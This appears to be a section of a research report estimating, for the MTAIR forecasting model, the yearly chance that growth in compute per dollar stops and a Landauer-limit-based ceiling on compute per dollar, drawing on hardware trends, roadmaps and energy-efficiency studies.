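Compute per dollar kept growing in 2025. According to Epoch AI, AI chips bought that year offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The 90% confidence interval for the trend since 2023 is 36% to 66% a year, but growth was very uneven. It was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An observer in mid-2024 could easily have mistaken the slowdown for the end of growth.

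The gains came despite shortages. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. However, the price-performance series is badly suited to detecting the effect of a shortage. It assigns most chips one price for their whole sales run, so it would not show a price rise caused by scarce memory during that run.

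There is no comparable answer for 2026 yet. The series ends with the fourth quarter of 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) repeats the estimate of 49% growth a year and adds no 2026 data.

The series also measures something narrower than MTAIR's compute per dollar. It counts the chip's purchase price but leaves out electricity and the rest of the server. It uses each chip's peak speed, which real workloads do not reach. Google's and Amazon's chips are entered at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, so they look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

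### Turning an unbroken record into a probability

Suppose growth has continued for n years without stopping. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, gives the chance that it stops in the next year as:

p = 1 / (n + 2)

After 60 unbroken years of growth, the rule gives 1.6%. It assumes that before seeing any data, the forecaster considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is the Beta distribution from the previous section with α and β both 1, and its average after n years of growth is 1/(n + 2).

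The same calculation also gives a distribution for p, which after 60 years of growth has 90% of its probability between 0.08% and 4.8%. A modeller should use this distribution rather than the average alone, for the reasons given earlier about uncertain hazards. It implies a 55% chance that growth lasts another 50 years, compared with 44% if p is exactly 1.6% (own arithmetic).

The hard part is choosing n. The table shows the results for several starting dates, counting to the end of 2025 (own arithmetic).

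| Count from | Reason for the choice | Unbroken years | Average p | 90% range for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | break in the long-run trend | 81 | 1.2% | 0.06–3.6% |
| 1965 | Moore's first prediction | 60 | 1.6% | 0.08–4.8% |
| 1985 | end of the slow decade | 40 | 2.4% | 0.1–7.0% |
| 2004 | chip clock speeds level off | 21 | 4.3% | 0.2–12.7% |
| 2011 | cost per transistor stops falling | 14 | 6.3% | 0.3–18.1% |

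The last row may be the most relevant to MTAIR, because it treats all growth since 2011 as post-Moore. It is also the least informative, since fourteen years without a stop are compatible with almost any p below 18%. The first row uses much more data, but most of it comes from the period when shrinking transistors made progress comparatively easy.

If post-Moore growth has yet to begin, n is zero and the rule gives a 50% chance that it stops in its first year. That figure comes entirely from the starting assumption that a yearly chance of 90% is as plausible as one of 1%, not from evidence about hardware.

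Other starting assumptions are just as defensible. A common alternative, a Beta distribution with both parameters at one half, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. It gives a yearly chance of stopping of 0.8% instead of 1.6% after 60 years, and 3.3% instead of 6.3% after 14. Counting six unbroken decades instead of 60 years gives a 12.5% chance of stopping in the next decade, equivalent to 1.3% a year (own arithmetic). With a long record, these choices change p by a factor of two at most, which is less than the effect of the starting date.

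Selection is a more serious problem. Forecasters study compute per dollar because it has grown for so long. If it had levelled off in 1980, few people would now apply the rule of succession to it. Choosing a record for its length makes p look too low, so the estimate needs to be checked against trends that did not last.

### Hardware trends that slowed or ended

The best-known case is Dennard scaling. For decades, smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, so chipmakers could fit more of them into the same area and run them faster without the chip overheating. Coyle and Hampton date the end of this relationship to about 2004. Clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, have been flat since the same year, according to an article on chip limits in the magazine Asterisk.

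Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. This helped with work that can be divided among cores, but much less with a single task that has to run in sequence. In Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks, the amount of integer arithmetic that a dollar's worth of CPU could complete rose about 12% a year from 2015 to 2022 when many tasks ran together. Speed per dollar on a single integer task rose about 6% a year, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the equivalent single-task test for floating-point arithmetic, performance per dollar fell about 13% a year (own arithmetic from their logarithmic rates). Coyle and Hampton suggest that rising demand for such processors and supply disruption after 2020 may have contributed.

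The price of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell exponentially until about 2010 and then stagnated. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a review of an earlier analysis of chip trends, the online writer Veedrac estimates that DRAM scaling now improves about twofold per decade, or 7% a year. In one recent step, from TSMC's 5-nanometre process to a version of its 3-nanometre process, the storage cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, did not shrink at all.

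Memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory delivers data, has also lagged behind processor speed. *Asterisk* reports that DRAM bandwidth rose 30-fold over twenty years while processor speed rose 90,000-fold, or 19% a year against 77% (own calculation). Compute per dollar counts only arithmetic, so it can rise faster than the useful work a dollar buys.

Cost per transistor is the measure closest to MTAIR's definition of Moore's law. *Asterisk*, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reports that this cost stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation in 2011. By the 3-nanometre generation, it had risen to its level of around 2005. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) finds that cost per gate has improved since the 28-nanometre generation, but more slowly than Moore's law would imply.

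Yet compute per dollar kept rising after each of these setbacks, because engineers found other ways to use a chip. *Transformative AI and Compute* attributes much of this to specialisation. Products with enough demand, such as AI, get chips designed for them and improve quickly, while everything else stays on general-purpose processors and improves slowly. But specialisation is partly a one-time gain, because a chip that already devotes most of its area to the required arithmetic has little left to reassign.

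The setbacks give a rough estimate of p. Suppose we date every trend from 1971, when the first microprocessor appeared, and count the levelling-off of clock speed in 2004, DRAM price in 2010 and cost per transistor in 2011 as stops. Together with compute per dollar, which kept growing to 2025, these trends give three stops in 166 trend-years. The rule of succession, extended to this case, estimates p as (stops + 1)/(years + 2), which is 2.4%. Without compute per dollar, the estimate is 3.5% (own arithmetic).

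This estimate also has a selection problem, but in the opposite direction, since these trends are well known partly because they ended. All three also depend on shrinking components, so they are not independent observations. Compute per dollar can keep growing after one component stops improving, because engineers can often substitute something else. The 3.5% estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for compute per dollar as a whole.

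### Cost curves of other technologies

Looking beyond computing gives a larger sample. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas for the cost of 62 technologies by using data up to various past dates to forecast later costs. A formula in which cost falls with cumulative production did best, but one in which cost falls at a steady yearly rate did almost as well.

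*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) used data on 53 technologies to work out how far such forecasts miss. It modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that the logarithm changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so forecast errors grow with the horizon.

Neither model contains a stopping event. Random shocks can slow progress for a while, but a long halt is very unlikely. If compute per dollar grows by 20% a year on average, with random shocks of about 20 percentage points, the chance of a decade with no net growth is only 0.2% (own arithmetic). A forecaster who fully believed such a model would set p close to zero.

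Studies of past cost curves support a low yearly chance of stopping, p, for the near future, but they provide little evidence about whether p stays low. Researchers can study cost curves only for technologies whose costs somebody recorded over many years, and people tend to keep records of products that are still improving. Forecasts tested over a decade or two also reveal little about an event that may occur once in fifty years. The studies do show that steady improvement is common and that a few poor years are weak evidence of a permanent end.

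### The rising effort behind each doubling

Steady progress in chips has required a large increase in research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) says that continued scaling needed "increasingly heroic efforts", but it also describes limits that engineers had got around.

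Research effort rose 18-fold over about 20 doublings, so each doubling needed about 16% more effort than the one before. If that pattern continued but the number of researchers stopped growing, each doubling would take about 16% longer than the last. If the first took two years, the tenth would take over seven, and all ten, a 1,000-fold improvement, would take 42 years instead of 20 (own arithmetic).

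Growth in this example slows down but never ends. Rising research costs are therefore better evidence for a low or falling growth rate, r, than for a high p. They could still cause an abrupt stop if progress depends on large indivisible investments, such as new chip factories. If no company can afford the next generation of factories, progress by that route stops abruptly. The research effort will also probably be harder to sustain in the future than in the past, which is a reason to doubt estimates of p that rely only on the long record.

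### When engineers expect shrinking to end

Engineering forecasts are more specific. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all of the improvement in their speed. The model extrapolates both until they reach a limit. It draws the limit on transistor size from a distribution with a minimum of 0.7 nanometres and most of its probability below 3 nanometres. The limit on the number of cores depends on how many transistors each core needs.

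Across 1,000 simulated projections, the median year in which transistors stop shrinking is 2030, and the median year in which the number of cores stops rising is 2033. GPU speed then levels off at between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, with the plateau beginning between 2027 and 2035.

This forecast covers only one design, and excludes stacked chips, new kinds of hardware and the specialised matrix circuits in AI chips. But it may be too optimistic in assuming that transistors keep shrinking at the historical pace until they reach the limit, because research costs could slow them sooner. It also predicts speed rather than price, which could still fall after speed levels off.

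Other forecasts give similar dates. The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which the chip industry uses to coordinate its plans, projected that the shrinking of basic chip dimensions would level off around 2028. Asterisk reports that the IRDS chair, Paolo Gargini, has predicted that the light-based process for printing circuits will reach its limits around 2029.

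But the roadmap's date has moved. An earlier edition projected that the half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines on a chip) would reach 8 nanometres in 2028 and stay there. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that the roadmap now puts 8 nanometres in 2033, followed by 7 nanometres in 2034. The industry has partly replaced shrinking with other improvements, such as moving power lines to the back of the chip. Veedrac leaves open whether the delay means that progress has stalled or that engineers keep finding easier gains elsewhere.

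MTAIR's calculation uses such forecasts to help set the year Moore's law ends, so using the 2027–2035 range directly as evidence for p would count the same event twice.

A constant yearly chance also fits such dates poorly. If a plateau were equally likely to begin in each of those nine years, the chance of it starting would be 11% in 2027 and, if it had not started earlier, 50% in 2034 (own arithmetic). A forecaster who expects the successor to flat silicon to meet a similar physical limit should use a yearly chance that rises over time.

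Some engineers expect no clear end. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, compares the limit to a wall that is soft at first and gradually hardens, and cautiously bets on another twenty years of high but slowing growth. In MTAIR, this would require a low p and a falling r, a combination the model does not allow.

### How earlier predictions turned out

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades, and their record helps show how much weight current forecasts deserve. In 1999, a roadmap for the American semiconductor industry warned that some of the problems of shrinking chip features to 100 nanometres by 2005 had "no known solutions". Transistor density rose about 300-fold over the next two decades.

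Some of the best-known predictions concern dates that have now passed or are close:

- Ray Kurzweil argued in 2001 that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, which implied exponential growth for at least another century. So far his claim has not faced a real test, because AI chips are still integrated circuits made of transistors.
- Ilkka Tuomi argued in 2002 that consumers would not want enough faster chips to pay for their development. Demand has grown instead, although much of it now comes from data centres. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 (own arithmetic).
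- Gordon Moore said in 2005 that transistors would reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years, or by 2025. Progress had slowed substantially by then, but manufacturers were still introducing denser chips.
- Pat Gelsinger, then a senior vice president at Intel, predicted in 2008 that Moore's law would continue through 2029. If he meant that compute per dollar would keep rising, he has been right so far. If he meant a doubling every eighteen months, or 59% a year, CPUs fell short almost immediately.

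Veedrac argued in 2021 that transistor density had followed its trend remarkably well and had room to grow much further. The analysis is a useful test because Veedrac later graded it. Four years on, density was below the trend, and TSMC's 3-nanometre process had raised the density of the best chips by only about 35%. Veedrac concedes underrating the problem with SRAM and overrating the chance that new kinds of memory would succeed. Meanwhile, AI chips improved so quickly, largely through specialised circuits, that the effect of density was too small to make out.

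Pessimists have made the opposite mistake. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* observed that successive Nvidia chips were improving more slowly and projected a 38-fold gain in cost-effectiveness over fifteen years, or 27% a year (own arithmetic). In the first three years, Epoch AI's measure grew nearly twice as fast. The comparison is loose because one figure uses the prices of whole systems and the other uses the prices of chips. Also, three years dominated by one new generation do not refute a fifteen-year forecast.

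Forecasters have generally been better at identifying which component would slow down than at predicting how the slowdown would affect compute per dollar. A forecast that transistors will stop shrinking around 2030 may well be correct, but there is little historical reason to conclude from it that growth in compute per dollar will stop at the same time.

### Changes of technology as a reference class

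The closest precedents for post-Moore growth are the occasions when one computing technology replaced another. In Nordhaus's data, vacuum tubes replaced relays in the 1940s, transistors replaced tubes between 1956 and 1961, and microprocessors replaced circuits of separate transistors in the 1970s. Growth continued each time. After three successes and no failures, the rule of succession gives a 20% chance that the next change fails. If such a change happens about every twenty years, this is equivalent to a 1.1% chance of failure a year (own arithmetic).

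There are only three past cases, and the next change could be harder. Transistors were in commercial computers years before tubes disappeared from them, and the first microprocessors appeared while manufacturers were still building machines without them. Optical computing and the other proposed replacements for transistors have not reached that stage, and *Asterisk* describes most of them as still in their infancy. Stacked chips are closer, but they extend silicon technology instead of replacing it, and they have problems, particularly heat.

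Such a risk is also concentrated at the time of the change, so a constant 1.1% a year understates it in the first few years after Moore's law ends.

### What counts as an end

All of these estimates depend on how the forecaster defines a stop. If a stop is any lasting loss of at least two fifths of the growth rate, the first table contains three for general-purpose processors, after 1975, 2005 and 2015. Three stops in the 77 years to 2022 give a p of 5.1% (own arithmetic). The dates of the breaks are approximate because both studies fixed the boundaries between periods in advance. Coyle and Hampton, for instance, chose 2015 mainly to space the boundaries evenly.

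If a stop means growth below 5% a year for several years, only the last of the three qualifies, and only for CPUs. If it means no growth for the rest of the century, the record cannot contain any stops yet, because not enough time has passed to confirm one.

Stops in MTAIR are permanent, so basing the yearly chance of stopping, p, on temporary slowdowns would make it too high. If the slowdown after 1975 had been treated as a stop, the model would have held compute per dollar flat from just before the fastest growth on record.

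Prices can also keep falling after the technology stops improving. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises Ajeya Cotra's reasons for expecting this in her 2020 report. When designs stop changing, manufacturers can spread research costs over more chips, buyers can use each chip for longer, and larger production runs become worthwhile. Her estimates imply that each effect would roughly double compute per dollar, multiplying it by about eight in total. That equals about eleven years of growth at 20% a year (own arithmetic), so a forecast of when chips will stop improving would give an earlier date than a forecast of when compute will stop getting cheaper.

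### A range for p

The long record puts the yearly chance of stopping at 1.2% to 1.6%, and the pooled hardware trends put it at 2.4% to 3.5%. A value below about 1% requires treating the whole period since the 1940s as a guide to what follows Moore's law, without allowing for selection or rising research costs. A value above about 6% requires either discarding all data from before 2011 or counting slowdowns as permanent stops.

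A yearly chance of 1% to 6%, with a central value near 3%, is therefore reasonable. A Beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 60 represents this range well. Its mean is 3.2%, its median is 2.7%, and 90% of its probability lies between 0.6% and 7.5%. These parameters are a judgement based on the evidence above, and no cited source estimates them.

With p drawn once per run from this distribution, post-Moore growth has a median duration of about 25 years and a 30% chance of lasting fifty. At the low end of the range, where p is 1%, the median duration is 69 years and the chance of fifty years of growth is 61%. At the high end, where p is 6%, the median is 11 years and the chance is under 5% (own arithmetic).

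## The thermodynamic ceiling on compute per dollar

In a run where growth of 20% a year lasts a century, compute per dollar rises by a factor of about 83 million (own arithmetic). MTAIR's ceiling rules out any such run that would break Landauer's limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961.

Landauer's limit is an amount of energy, while the ceiling K is a multiple of compute per dollar. The MTAIR team does not describe how to convert one into the other. The conversion needs an electricity price, an estimate of how many bits each FLOP erases, and an allowance for the cost of hardware. All three are much less certain than the limit itself.

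### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A bit of memory is a physical object with two distinguishable states, such as a capacitor that is either charged or empty. Erasing it means putting it into a chosen state, say 1, whatever state it was in before. The minimum heat follows in three steps:

1. Entropy depends on the number of microscopic arrangements, W, that a system could be in. The formula is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has twice as many possible arrangements as a bit that is certainly 1, so erasure lowers its entropy by k ln 2.
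2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
3. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. The heat must therefore be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C, kT ln 2 is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules.

The same argument applies to logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If the inputs are random, the gate loses 1.19 bits on average (own arithmetic). A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs.

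### Laboratory tests

The heat is so small that nobody tested the principle directly for fifty years. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues used a glass bead in water as a one-bit memory. A laser held the bead in one of two energy wells, the left for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead to the right and raised the barrier again. The slower they did this, the closer the average heat came to the limit.

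The erasure was incomplete, since the bead reached the intended well at most about 95% of the time. Unreliable erasure has a lower minimum, which at a 90% success rate is 0.37 kT instead of 0.69 kT (own arithmetic from the team's formula).

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. They tracked a fluorescent particle with a camera and used voltages to push it as if it were in a double well. The work, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, which matches kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. They also ran a control that raised and lowered the barrier without pushing the particle to one side. The particle could end up in either well, so the cycle erased nothing, and the work was only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is strong evidence that the work is required to erase information and not simply to move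 the particle.

Other teams have used systems closer to real memory. *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and colleagues, 2016) reports erasing bits stored in tiny magnets. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing*, erasing a bit took about 6 × 10^−21 joules, twice the limit but consistent with it within experimental uncertainty.

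Ordinary computer memory does worse. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, counted single electrons in a silicon DRAM cell and found that it could not reach the limit even with effectively unlimited time. A DRAM cell has only one energy well, so a stored charge is out of equilibrium and releases extra heat as it drains away. The heat also increased as errors became rarer. They expect the same constraint to apply to much of modern electronics, which is also built from transistors and capacitors.

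### The dispute over the principle

Some philosophers and physicists doubt that processing information in itself requires dissipating energy. Norton (2025) argues in *Too Good to be True* that the usual derivation of this requirement confuses two kinds of probability. A gas molecule in a box keeps moving between the two halves, and thermodynamic entropy describes that movement. But a stored bit stays where it is, so a 50% probability that it is a 1 describes only an observer's uncertainty.

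This objection makes little difference to the ceiling. Norton derives another formula from the volumes of physical states that represent 0 and 1. If the two volumes are equal, that formula also gives a minimum entropy increase of k ln 2, whatever the probability that the bit is a 1.

Norton also argues that random thermal motion can undo any molecular-scale step, and that suppressing this motion creates entropy of k times the logarithm of the odds of success. Odds of 10^15 to 1 would require creating about 50 times k ln 2 of entropy (own arithmetic). This would make the ceiling lower than Landauer's limit implies. Norton's *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* presents the problem as a general obstacle to thermodynamically reversible computing.

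Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, argues against sceptics that the principle follows rigorously from statistical physics. In his account, a purely random bit is already entropy, so moving it into the surroundings need not increase the total. A computed bit is correlated with the data that produced it, and total entropy rises because that correlation is lost when the bit turns into heat. Jordan and Manikandan (2019), in *In response to "A Hot Mess"*, add that if erasure did not have to increase entropy, an engine run on information about a single molecule could violate the second law.

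By both sides' formulas, a conventional chip needs at least kT ln 2 of energy to erase a bit with two equal states. The disagreement matters much more for reversible computing.

### From joules to dollars

Since even free hardware needs electricity, Landauer's limit sets an upper bound:

maximum FLOP per dollar = 1 / (electricity price per joule × minimum energy per FLOP)

The minimum energy per FLOP is kT ln 2 multiplied by the number of bits that the FLOP erases.

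At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industrial customers paid in 2023, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules. At Landauer's limit, that is enough to erase 1.25 × 10^28 bits. If each FLOP erases 1,000 bits, the ceiling is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP per dollar (own arithmetic).

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. This is 5 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar of electricity, so the ceiling in this example is about 250,000 times higher (own arithmetic).

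### How many bits does a FLOP erase?

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, and the plausible range is wide. Forethought assumes only 10 erasures for an operation on 8-bit numbers. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which erases 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. The same reasoning gives about 20 erasures for a 16-bit operation (own arithmetic).

To get that low, a machine would have to avoid discarding information at each logic gate. Frank argues that this is possible in principle, because a physical system could move from the old state of a whole circuit to the new one in a single step. Conventional chips instead overwrite the output of one gate after another.

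An upper estimate can be based on the work of Ho and colleagues, who start from an efficient 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of which switch during an operation. After allowing for control circuits and other overheads, they estimate that an optimal chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per 4-bit FLOP. The number of gates in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the precision, so a 16-bit FLOP would need 16 times as many switches, or 480 to 48,000 (own arithmetic).

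The H100 falls within this range. It has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit FLOP it performs in a clock cycle, so if a tenth of them switch each cycle, each FLOP takes about 15,000 switches (own arithmetic). However, several transistors may switch to change one output bit, so there are probably fewer erasures than switches.

A range of 20 to 50,000 erasures per 16-bit FLOP is therefore defensible, with a geometric midpoint of 1,000. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, this range puts the ceiling between 2.5 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP per dollar (own arithmetic).

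### Hardware costs and the value of K

Hardware makes up most of the cost of compute today. Ho and colleagues give a price of $30,000 for an H100 in August 2023 and estimate that running it at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity, which is about one eleventh of the total.

Compute per dollar can therefore rise by more than energy efficiency does, because hardware can also get cheaper. Let H be the largest possible gain in energy efficiency and s the share of today's cost that goes on electricity. If the electricity price stays the same, then:

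highest possible K = H / s

With H at 200 and s at one eleventh, K could reach 2,200 only if hardware became free. If hardware instead became 1,000 times cheaper per FLOP, compute per dollar would rise about 730-fold (own arithmetic). In both cases, setting K equal to the gain in energy efficiency would end the modelled growth too early.

At today's prices, a chip that used no electricity would raise compute per dollar by only 10%. The energy limit becomes important once hardware is much cheaper. That could happen partly through lower profit margins, since Ho and colleagues note that electricity costs are becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing the chips before markups.

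K also depends on the starting point, which in MTAIR would be the beginning of post-Moore growth. If compute per dollar increases tenfold between the H100 and that date, a ceiling measured from the H100 must be divided by ten to get K.

### Noise and speed

A chip that used exactly kT ln 2 per switch would make too many errors to be useful. Thermal noise carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E with probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt, which is one half when E is kT ln 2. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If each transistor has one chance to fail per cycle, keeping errors below one a second requires a barrier of about 46 kT, or 67 times Landauer's limit (own arithmetic).

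Ho and colleagues assume that a switch in an optimal conventional chip would use between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules. This is about 10 to 350 times the limit (own arithmetic). In principle a circuit could recover the energy in the barrier, but conventional chips discharge their transistors rapidly and lose most of it as heat.

Erasing a bit faster also takes more energy. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) explains that any erasure in a finite time releases more than kT ln 2. In the experiment by Jun and colleagues, the excess was inversely proportional to the length of the cycle. Their fit implies that a 15-second cycle uses about three times the limit, and that getting within 10% of the limit requires a cycle of about five minutes (own arithmetic). These times do not apply to chips, because electronic bits respond far faster than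 a particle in water, but the trade-off between speed and energy still applies. *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure* (2026) identifies finite speed as a source of additional dissipation in DRAM cells.

### Wires and voltage

Landauer's limit covers only the energy needed to erase information, but chips also use energy to move it, because a wire charges or discharges each time a signal changes. In the figures that Ho and colleagues compile, a 16-bit FLOP takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), moving one bit across a chip takes 0.6 picojoules, and reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore uses as much energy as about 500 FLOPs (own arithmetic).

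The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length, its capacitance per unit length and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per unit length stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Wires get shorter only as long as transistors keep shrinking.

Lowering the voltage could save more, because energy use scales with the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts would reduce energy use almost 400-fold, but a transistor would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings. Among the studies Ho and colleagues cite, one finds the lowest energy use at about 0.2 volts, which would give a 12-fold saving, and another puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, which would give only a twofold saving (own arithmetic).

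### A tighter limit for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues combine these constraints to estimate a limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. Their model adds the energy used by transistors to the energy used by wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They give each quantity a range, draw random values from it and calculate the resulting efficiency. At the geometric midpoints of the ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules per 4-bit FLOP (own arithmetic). Improving transistors alone would then at most halve the total energy per FLOP.

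The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 at 16-bit precision, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. In their summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues put the remaining improvement at 50 to 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that gains end before reaching about 200 times. GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years (own arithmetic).

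The model probably underestimates the energy that memory uses, because it estimates wire length mainly from the circuits that do arithmetic and leaves out the longer connections to DRAM. The H100's measured power use includes more than arithmetic, so comparing the model's limit with it may exaggerate how much real workloads can gain. The ranges are also judgements, and Ho and colleagues call the result a first attempt. The paper gives 4 × 10^−21 joules for kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin, which is the value of kT, but the error hardly matters because the range for energy per switch spans a factor of 33.

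### What could move the ceiling

The ceiling on compute per dollar depends on the price of electricity. It is twice as high at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour as at $0.10. If the price fell by 2% a year for fifty years, the ceiling would rise about 2.7-fold (own arithmetic), so compute per dollar could keep growing slowly after chips stopped improving.

Very large projects might also push up the price of electricity. A government project with MTAIR's budget of about $200 billion could buy 7 × 10^18 joules at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (own arithmetic). This is over 1% of the world's primary energy consumption in 2021, which Ho and colleagues put at 5 × 10^20 joules. A project buying that much in a year would probably have to pay more per kilowatt-hour.

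Cooling a chip lowers kT ln 2, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as this saves. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the limit is about a quarter of its value at 300 kelvin. Even an ideal refrigerator, however, needs 2.9 joules of work to move each joule of heat from the chip to surroundings at 300 kelvin. The total is again kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin (own arithmetic), and real refrigerators need more work. A colder location does reduce the total, though moving from 300 to 273 kelvin saves only 9%.

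Ordinary cooling also adds to the electricity bill. If it raised a data centre's consumption by 20%, the ceiling would fall by 17% (own arithmetic).

Numerical precision has a much larger effect. Ho and colleagues assume that energy per FLOP rises with the square of the number of bits, so their limit is 16 times higher for 4-bit than for 16-bit arithmetic. AI developers already use lower precision for many tasks, but a 4-bit operation does less work than a 16-bit one, and precision cannot be reduced indefinitely. The estimate of compute required for HLMI has to use the same precision as the ceiling, or this mismatch alone could make the model wrong by a factor of 16.

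### Published estimates of the remaining gain

According to published estimates, energy efficiency can still improve by about 100-fold to several million-fold. The estimates differ mainly because they compare different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | H100 with the best possible CMOS chip, 16-bit | about 200 times |
| Forethought, current technology | based on the estimate above | about 100 times |
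| A 2020 transistor | one switch with one bit erasure | about 1,000 times |
| Example above (own arithmetic) | H100 with Landauer's limit, 1,000 erasures per 16-bit FLOP | about 250,000 times |
| Forethought, Landauer's limit | recent chips with 10 erasures per 8-bit FLOP | about 3 million times |

Forethought's figure for current technology is the CMOS estimate rounded down to two orders of magnitude, so the two do not confirm each other.

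The smallest unit used in these estimates is the transistor. One made with the 5-nanometre process of 2020 takes about 3 × 10^−18 joules to switch, roughly 1,000 times Landauer's limit. Bérut and colleagues wrote in 2012 that logic operations already used about 1,000 times the limit, and cited predictions that chips would reach it within a couple of decades.

The switching energy of a single transistor is a poor guide to the energy use of a whole chip. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switched in every cycle at that energy, they would use about 44 of its 700 watts (own arithmetic). Reducing the switching energy 1,000-fold would then save only 6% of the chip's power unless the wires and the rest of the circuit also improved. But a design that also needed fewer switches and shorter wires could improve by far more than 1,000 times, so the estimate isn't an upper bound either.

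Forethought's estimate of Landauer's limit is high because it assumes ideal operations. At 8-bit precision, it is about 25,000 times the CMOS limit. At the midpoints of the CMOS ranges, a factor of about 60 comes from using more than kT ln 2 per switch to resist noise, and a factor of 120 comes from counting 1,200 switches instead of 10 erasures. Wires and averaging over wide ranges explain the remaining factor of 3.5 (own arithmetic).

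The sources also start from different estimates of current efficiency. Forethought puts current chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, seven times the figure for the H100. Lower numerical precision may explain part of the gap. Combining one source's starting point with another's limit can therefore change the result by almost a factor of ten.

### Choosing a ceiling

K should be a distribution, because even its order of magnitude is uncertain. The right distribution depends on which technologies the forecast includes. The table gives three options relative to the H100, assuming electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (own arithmetic, using the ranges above).

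| What the forecast allows | Central gain in energy efficiency | Plausible range | Central K if hardware were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional CMOS chips | 200 | 40–1,000 | 2,200 |
| New devices that switch reliably but still erase information | 4,000 | 300–50,000 | 45,000 |
| Any hardware that erases information, at Landauer's limit | 250,000 | 5,000–12 million | 2.7 million |

The CMOS ceiling suits forecasts for the next two or three decades if the forecaster expects chips to remain electronic and broadly conventional. It should also apply to stacked silicon chips, one of MTAIR's candidates for post-Moore growth, if they use ordinary transistors. It does not apply to optical or spin-based computing, which Ho and colleagues exclude.

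If growth comes from such a new technology, the middle row is more realistic than Landauer's limit. It multiplies the limit by 60 to allow for reliable switching, but doesn't include losses in wires. This adjustment is rough and isn't based on a published estimate, and reliable switching could need a quite different amount of energy in a device that doesn't store charge.

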